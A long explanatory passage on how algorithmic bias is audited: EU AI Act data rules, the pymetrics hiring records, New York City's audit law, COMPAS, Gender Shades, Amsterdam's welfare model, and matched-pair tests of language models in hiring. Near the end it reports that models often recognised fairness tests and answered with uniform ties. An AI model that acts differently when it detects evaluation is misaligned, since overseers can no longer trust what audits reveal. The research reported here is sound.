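All these checks except the review of what a label means require knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations never recorded this. Even in the X-ray collections that researchers use to study race, the patient's race was unknown for 15.3% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28.2% in CheXpert. Gichoya and colleagues also left out Hispanic patients, because the collections recorded them differently, and groups such as Native Americans, because there were too few patients.

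An auditor can guess the missing attribute, but the guesses distort the result. The lender that approved 40% of group A and 10% of group B had a gap of 30 points. It approved half the applicants with good postcodes and nobody else. An auditor who didn't know the groups might assume that everyone with a good postcode belongs to A and everyone else to B. This would be right for 80% of applicants, but the measured gap would be 50 points.

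The auditor might instead guess from surnames. If these guesses are also right 80% of the time in each group but have no other connection with the decision, the approval rates would appear to be 34% and 16%, a gap of 18 points. Although this method is as accurate as the first, it understates the gap instead of exaggerating it. The auditor therefore needs to know how the mistakes relate to the decisions as well as how common they are, which usually means obtaining the true attribute for at least a sample of people.

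### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires parts of this procedure. Article 10 applies to providers (roughly, the developers) of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the labels must meet these standards too.

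Article 10 sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups and doesn't name a test for proxies. It covers datasets, so complying with it would not by itself reveal the effect of a lender's cut-off.

Another part of EU law limits testing for racial bias because it restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The extension explicitly creates no duty for these newly included organisations to look for bias.

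Use of the data must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In January, EU data protection authorities had recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reports. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the records, limit access to them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

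Two of these conditions could hinder audits. One bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, which on a plain reading makes it hard to share the data with an outside auditor. The other requires an organisation to delete the data once it has fixed the bias, so it may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. Even with permission to use such data, a lender that never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has to ask them.

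The same amendment postponed the duties in Article 10, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so that developers can begin testing before the duties start.

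The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. According to the German standards body DIN's entry for it, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it will cover both bias in the data and bias from choices such as the design of the algorithm. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and user's own specification of the system, so how much a lender must do to meet the standard may depend on what the lender writes in that specification.

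## Audits of the decisions of deployed systems

A lender could meet every EU requirement for its training data and still choose an approval cut-off that rejects most applicants from one group. An auditor needs records of the decisions to detect this, but companies rarely release them.

### Four million job applications

The company pymetrics, which sold hiring software, did release them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not block its publication.

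Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. A position attracted 2,404 applications on average, and the models recommended 58.2% of applicants per position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reading their applications.

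There were good reasons to expect equal treatment of applicants. The games did not ask for names or hobbies that might reveal an applicant's race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from all its models. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The company's own researchers had compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

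### The four-fifths rule, job by job

That scrutiny usually starts with the four-fifths rule, which federal guidelines set in 1978 as a threshold of 0.8 for impact ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can lead to an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

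Small groups often produce low ratios by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant. They calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If a model treated two groups alike, z would be 1.96 or more in size about one time in 20. Suppose a model recommends 24 of 40 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.34, so the gap could easily be luck. If the model recommends 60 of 100 and 45 of 100, the ratio is still 0.75 but z is 2.12.

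Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above four-fifths.

However, the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions included in the comparison of Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

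Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to be luck and sets a stricter standard for those near the top of the list. Among 772 tests, the result in 100th place needs a probability below 0.0065 instead of 0.05. The method finds the last result that meets the standard for its rank, then keeps that result and everything above it. This limits the expected share of false positives among the kept results to 5%. After the correction, 82 positions remained.

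| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

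Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications Black applicants made to these positions, an average gap of 29 percentage points.

Gaps between the sexes were much rarer. The researchers found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

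### What the pooled figures hid

The difference arises mainly because about three-quarters of Black applicants' applications went to other positions, so a 29-point gap in the remaining quarter lowered their overall selection rate by only about 7 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the difference with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Averaging the two would make the tool look fair. Such offsetting can happen, but it explains little of the pymetrics result, since hardly any positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

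The exact figures are uncertain because about 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as a member of any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the problem, because some of these applicants belonged to the affected groups and some positions had too few identified applicants to test. This is a good argument that they undercounted the people and positions affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race do better or worse at the games than people who don't.

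The researchers also had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not check whether the recommendations were accurate, or whether another method would have served the employers equally well with smaller gaps. The study did not compare the models with the way these employers had chosen people before, so it does not support Stanford HAI's claim, in its summary, that such tools "increase racial bias". It also covers only one vendor, whose games differ from software that reads CVs. Only about a third of the applicants who named a country lived in the United States, so the US law whose standard the study used did not apply to many of the decisions.

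The legal status of that standard is in doubt. President Trump targeted disparate-impact liability in a 2025 executive order, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing such liability contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. Auditors can still use the ratio to measure the size of a gap even if the law changes.

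### The same people rejected everywhere

Employers who use the same vendor may also reject the same people. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendations. If rejections had been independent, each with the average probability of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Bommasani and colleagues also used a more careful baseline that allows for differences between positions. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position they applied to than this baseline predicted.

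Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so similar models kept judging the same performance. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and the number of total rejections was about what independent decisions would produce.

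The researchers then asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. Each got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, and under more realistic assumptions an applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were independent, 10 would be enough. An audit of a single employer could not detect this problem. The problem also need not involve a protected attribute, since the people every model rejects may have nothing in common except how they play the games.

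### New York City's compulsory audits

Pooling matters in practice because New York City's Local Law 144 allows it. The law, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

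If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead reports how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. The employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and they all belong to one group, the published impact ratio would be 1, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.

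Auditors may combine data from many employers and many kinds of job. Bommasani and colleagues say the city's own example of the calculation appears to do this, and they recommend testing each position separately. With pooled data, a vendor with pymetrics's record could publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, and readers would not learn about the 82 positions.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits, since the city keeps no public collection of them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. For 62% of the audits they could not tell which job the tool was for. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, and several employers seem to have posted results from the same analysis.

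The law also permits invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some of these reports used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference it could make. If a tool selected a of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants of unknown group might all belong to it too, the group's true selection rate lies between

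a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most selected group also has a selection rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 1. If the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be as low as 0.67, if all 50 belong to this group and none were selected, or as high as 1.33, if all 50 belong to it and all were selected. Calculated this way, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

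Even if the reported ratios are taken at face value, 53% of the audits contained at least one below 0.8. An earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found 96% of 386 ratios above 0.8, which sounds more reassuring. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%.

### Who complies and who checks

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. The rest aren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, for example because the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Wright and colleagues call this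 "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with poor results also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the results in published audits may well be better than average.

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

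According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 companies in the review came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore could not have caught an employer that failed to publish a required audit. Timko and Schmidt, whose own firm conducts audits under the law, report that the city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

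Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division. It advises companies to list the automated tools they use for employment decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But better enforcement would not fix the measures themselves, because an employer could comply fully and still publish pooled ratios based on the median score.

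### Comparing decisions with what happened

Selection rates also don't show whether a model's decisions were right. Some of the best-known audits compared a model's outputs with a record of what turned out to be true.

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the COMPAS risk tool. They obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced charges for a new offence within two years. In the table, "higher risk" covers the tool's medium and high categories.

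| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| People with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to get a low one. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the last row was the right comparison because it shows that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups. Both sides calculated correctly, and Chouldechova's identity explains why a tool with similar predictive values had unequal error rates when the groups reoffended at different rates.

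Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that the data behind the dispute included too many reoffenders, because ProPublica had applied its two-year limit correctly only to people who did not reoffend. This inflated the reoffending rates and therefore the predictive values. It had little effect on the error rates, which Angwin and colleagues had calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Correcting the mistake does not solve the problem Fogliato and colleagues studied, that arrests are an imperfect record of who reoffended.

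*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, avoided that difficulty by testing programs on a task whose answers were easier to check. They gave photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The programs' overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%. For lighter-skinned men the rates were at most 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

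Buolamwini and Gebru also showed how companies could have missed these errors. In two standard collections of test photographs, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the faces. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection, so even an error rate of 34.7% for them would add 1.5 percentage points to a program's overall error rate. These collections were for testing, and the companies had not disclosed their training data, so the study could not establish that unbalanced training data caused the errors. The study did affect the companies. In a follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

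### When the model predicts the wrong thing

US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, scoring them by their predicted treatment costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so comparing them with actual costs would not have revealed the algorithm's flaw. The audit that exposed it also needed data on something other than cost.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) also had the patients' medical records, so in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* they could count how many chronic illnesses people with the same score had. At the score for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a correct prediction of cost underestimated Black patients'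 need. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) also cite these figures in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy, so auditors should ask who chose the objective and what the alternatives were. The health study supports this argument, but it also shows that auditors can sometimes test an objective with data. This was possible in the health study because hospitals record illnesses as well as bills. An employer whose only record of performance is managers' ratings has no comparable data to check those ratings against.

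### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and it did much of what critics of earlier systems had asked for. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, recounts how the city consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients. The recipients sharply criticised the project. Lighthouse worked on the story with MIT Technology Review, which published Guo and Geiger (2025), *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

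Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model whose workings people can read. The model used 15 inputs, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and flagged applicants who scored above 0.56 for investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a wrong flag could do harm even if the applicant eventually received the money.

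The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse calculated several measures for this first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
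| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure was also practical, because the city could calculate it by investigating only the people the model flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

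To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That is too strong, because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed its analysis of bias among the advantages of the new approach.

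From June to August 2023 the city used the model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and Lighthouse dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

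Lighthouse can explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have reduced wrong flags, but the cut-off does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the difference may be chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The new applicants may also have differed from the old ones. Reweighting balances a model's errors on the cases the developer already has, and that balance may not hold for different people. The same could be true of pymetrics, which trained its models on employees and past players and then used them on applicants.

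The model's readability did not prevent any of this. Staff could see how each input affected a score, but they could not predict who would apply the following summer. The caseworkers' own screening had not been neutral either. Before the pilot, they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. During the pilot the model completely replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

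Lighthouse never saw individual records, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. This gave them results they could not otherwise have had, but they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### What decision records leave out

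Even complete and accurate records of a system's decisions don't show why it made them. The pymetrics data show that some models recommended Black applicants much less often, but the gap could come from the games, the employees an employer chose as examples, or differences between the people who applied to each job. An experimenter can rule out differences between applicants by changing one detail of an application and keeping the rest the same.

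Records of applications leave out everyone who never applied. For example, an employer might advertise jobs where few people in group B will see them. If groups A and B each have 100 qualified people, all 100 in A might apply but only 20 in B. If the employer hires half of each group's applicants, the selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1, yet 50 people from A get jobs and only 10 from B do. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare the applicants with everyone qualified for the jobs, which requires data from outside the company.

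The hardest missing information to recover is how people the model turned down would have fared. A court that jails a defendant does not learn whether that person would have reoffended if released, and an employer does not learn how well a rejected applicant would have worked. The repayment records of the lender that used income and postcode show that everyone it approved in both groups repaid, but they do not include the 60 people it refused who would have repaid.

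The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its model refuses. About 40% of the sample would repay in each group, because 24 of the 60 people refused in A and 36 of the 90 refused in B are good payers. The lender turned away 37.5% of A's good payers and 78% of B's, but the auditor has to take the number refused in each group into account to find this, since the repayment rates alone suggest equal treatment. The test is expensive because 60% of these loans would go bad, and for decisions such as whether to release defendants, choosing at random may be unacceptable.

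## Experiments that change one detail and compare the outputs

An experiment with invented applicants costs much less than lending to a random selection of refused applicants. It can show whether a particular detail, such as a name, changes the decision, but it can't show who would have repaid. The tester makes two copies of an application that differ only in that detail, submits both and compares the decisions. Researchers call this a matched-pair test.

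### From employers to language models

The method comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés under Black-sounding or white-sounding names. The white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compares this result with its own tests of language models. In a later experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US companies, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

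A matched-pair test gives better evidence of cause than records such as those from pymetrics, because the tester decides which name goes on which résumé. Stronger résumés therefore can't end up mostly under one kind of name. If the answers still differ systematically, the name caused the difference.

Language models allow an even closer comparison. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so economists usually vary the résumés a little and assign the names at random, which reveals only an average effect. A tester can submit the same résumé to a language model under each name in separate requests, with no record of the first. But the model may give different answers to identical requests, so a single changed decision is weak evidence of bias, and the tester needs to compare many pairs of résumés.

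The test is narrower than an outcome check. The lender that scores applicants on income and postcode would pass a test that changed only their group. The tester would have to think of changing the postcode to find the source of the gap in approvals. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to cover proxies by resetting a person's protected attributes and every listed proxy to the favoured group's values, then scoring the person again. This method still misses unlisted proxies. When Barach corrected the decisions it flagged, the impact ratio improved but still failed the legal standard, because inputs that counted as merit also carried information about group.

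### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether models that pass simple tests also treat people equally in more realistic ones. They took 111 résumés of people in information technology, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

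With simple prompts, four models that anyone can download showed gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. The gap for one of the four, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

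The largest gaps, averaged over the four anti-discrimination wordings, reached 12 points. They always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page, which praised having people from all backgrounds and so might have caused the gaps. They also found gaps in the same direction with material from General Motors and Palantir.

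They do not explain why realistic details matter so much. This may be partly because the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants with the simple prompts, which left few borderline candidates whose outcome a name could change. With realistic details, Mistral accepted only 40%. Barach makes a similar point about scoring models, where a small shift in score changes the decision only for people near the cut-off. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because two of the four models still accepted about 80% of candidates with realistic details and became biased too.

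Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The two pairs of colleges are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing, but a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. Suppressing the models' internal signal for race shrank the gap, which is the best evidence that race was involved.

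### Twenty-nine models and the effect of alignment

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in a block on the résumé, rather than using names or colleges to hint at race. They generated 100 candidate profiles for each of 177 US occupations and made eight versions of each profile. They then asked each of 29 language models to make 70,800 choices between two different candidates.

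The two candidates also differed in qualifications, so this is not strictly a matched-pair test. But every profile came in all eight versions, so qualifications did not go with any one group, and a regression could separate the effects:

log(chance of choosing candidate 1 / chance of choosing candidate 2) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (order of presentation).

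A positive β means that belonging to the group helps when the qualifications and order are the same. The table gives results for the 20 models that had gone through alignment training, in which developers train a model on selected examples to follow instructions and respect human norms. The last column comes from a review of 169 experiments on human employers.

| Candidate | Advantage with language models | Wins in 100 choices against an equal rival | Advantage with human employers |
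|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | +13% | 53 | +4% |
| Black, against white | +8% | 52 | −32% |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | −6% | 48 | −41% |

All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but only some favoured disabled candidates. How much the models differ from human employers depends on which study of employers they are compared with. In the experiment that sent employers 83,000 applications, the racial gap was only about 9%.

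Wang and colleagues then compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions. After alignment, the advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%. They conclude that alignment amplifies the role of demographics in hiring.

However, the models hardly responded to qualifications before alignment either, and their choices were close to random. Alignment multiplied the weights on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5, so much of the change happened because the models began to respond to the résumés at all. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half, and the penalty for disability shrank.

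Something in alignment must make disabled candidates fare worse than the other two groups. Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with published training data. Among conversations meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% race and 5.8% gender. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but testing it would require retraining a model on more balanced data.

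### Clues that survive anonymisation

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that employers often remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination, and tests the details that remain. For each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, the researchers generated a plain résumé and 40 copies with an extra section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, an Indian woman's résumé might mention Tamil and classical dance, and a Chinese man's might mention Mandarin and a robotics club.

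The 18 models the researchers tested identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. When the researchers removed the languages as well as the other clues, one model's accuracy score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Gender was harder to hide by deleting a single line, because activities, volunteering and hobbies each hinted at it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar evidence that nine other models inferred demographic identity from the ordinary prose of anonymised résumés.

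Tan and colleagues then had each model compare every altered résumé with the plain one. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 out of 8, and Indian candidates did worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, Chinese and Caucasian candidates again ranked highest, Malay women ranked lowest, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. The gaps in the head-to-head comparisons were moderate. In a typical model, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by 6 or 7 percentage points, while simply adding the extra section moved the average win rate about 10 points away from an even split.

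A robotics club may be a fair reason to prefer someone for a technical job, so Tan and colleagues ran a version that changed only the languages, in jobs that did not require any particular language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tried. The same applicants would lose out even if, as a recruiter might argue, Mandarin is useful in Singapore when an advertisement doesn't ask for it.

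### Why the studies disagree about who benefits

These results conflict, and other studies add to the disagreement, partly because the answer depends on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns and asked three questions about each. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men and generally rated women as better qualified, but most offered women less pay. A tester who asked only about hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women.

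Keita and colleagues also tested whether models estimate different salaries for men and women. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, each prompted to act first as a regular recruiter and then as a senior hiring expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The résumés described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", because people often describe candidates that way, and also differed in phrases about leadership and a sentence about colleagues. When Keita and colleagues gave 300 résumés identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of the eight combinations they tried. In those four, the effect accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the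 descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

The most careful test of names alone found almost no effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A larger follow-up on ranking job applicants ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking.

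| Study | What changes | What the model decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronouns, or college | Whether to interview | Black and female candidates, in realistic prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated gender, race and disability | Which of two to choose | Women, Black and non-disabled candidates |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities and hobbies | Which of two is better, or a score | Chinese and Caucasian men |
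| Gerszberg and colleagues | Name or pronouns | Hiring, qualification and pay | Women for hiring, men for pay |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, wording and affiliations | Salary | Men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, decision and ranking | No reliable difference |

The studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Some of their results are consistent, though. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found very little bias in simple ones. Developers have probably trained models not to react to race when someone states it or signals it with a familiar name, but that training may not extend to clues such as a hobby or a language. Bias may also differ between newer and older models. Vohra and Ravikiran cite Gao and colleagues, who found that its direction reversed between generations.

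Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a ranking that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference either. The researchers therefore relied on groups in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, which the models described as a test only 2% of the time. In these groups, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any difference between names.

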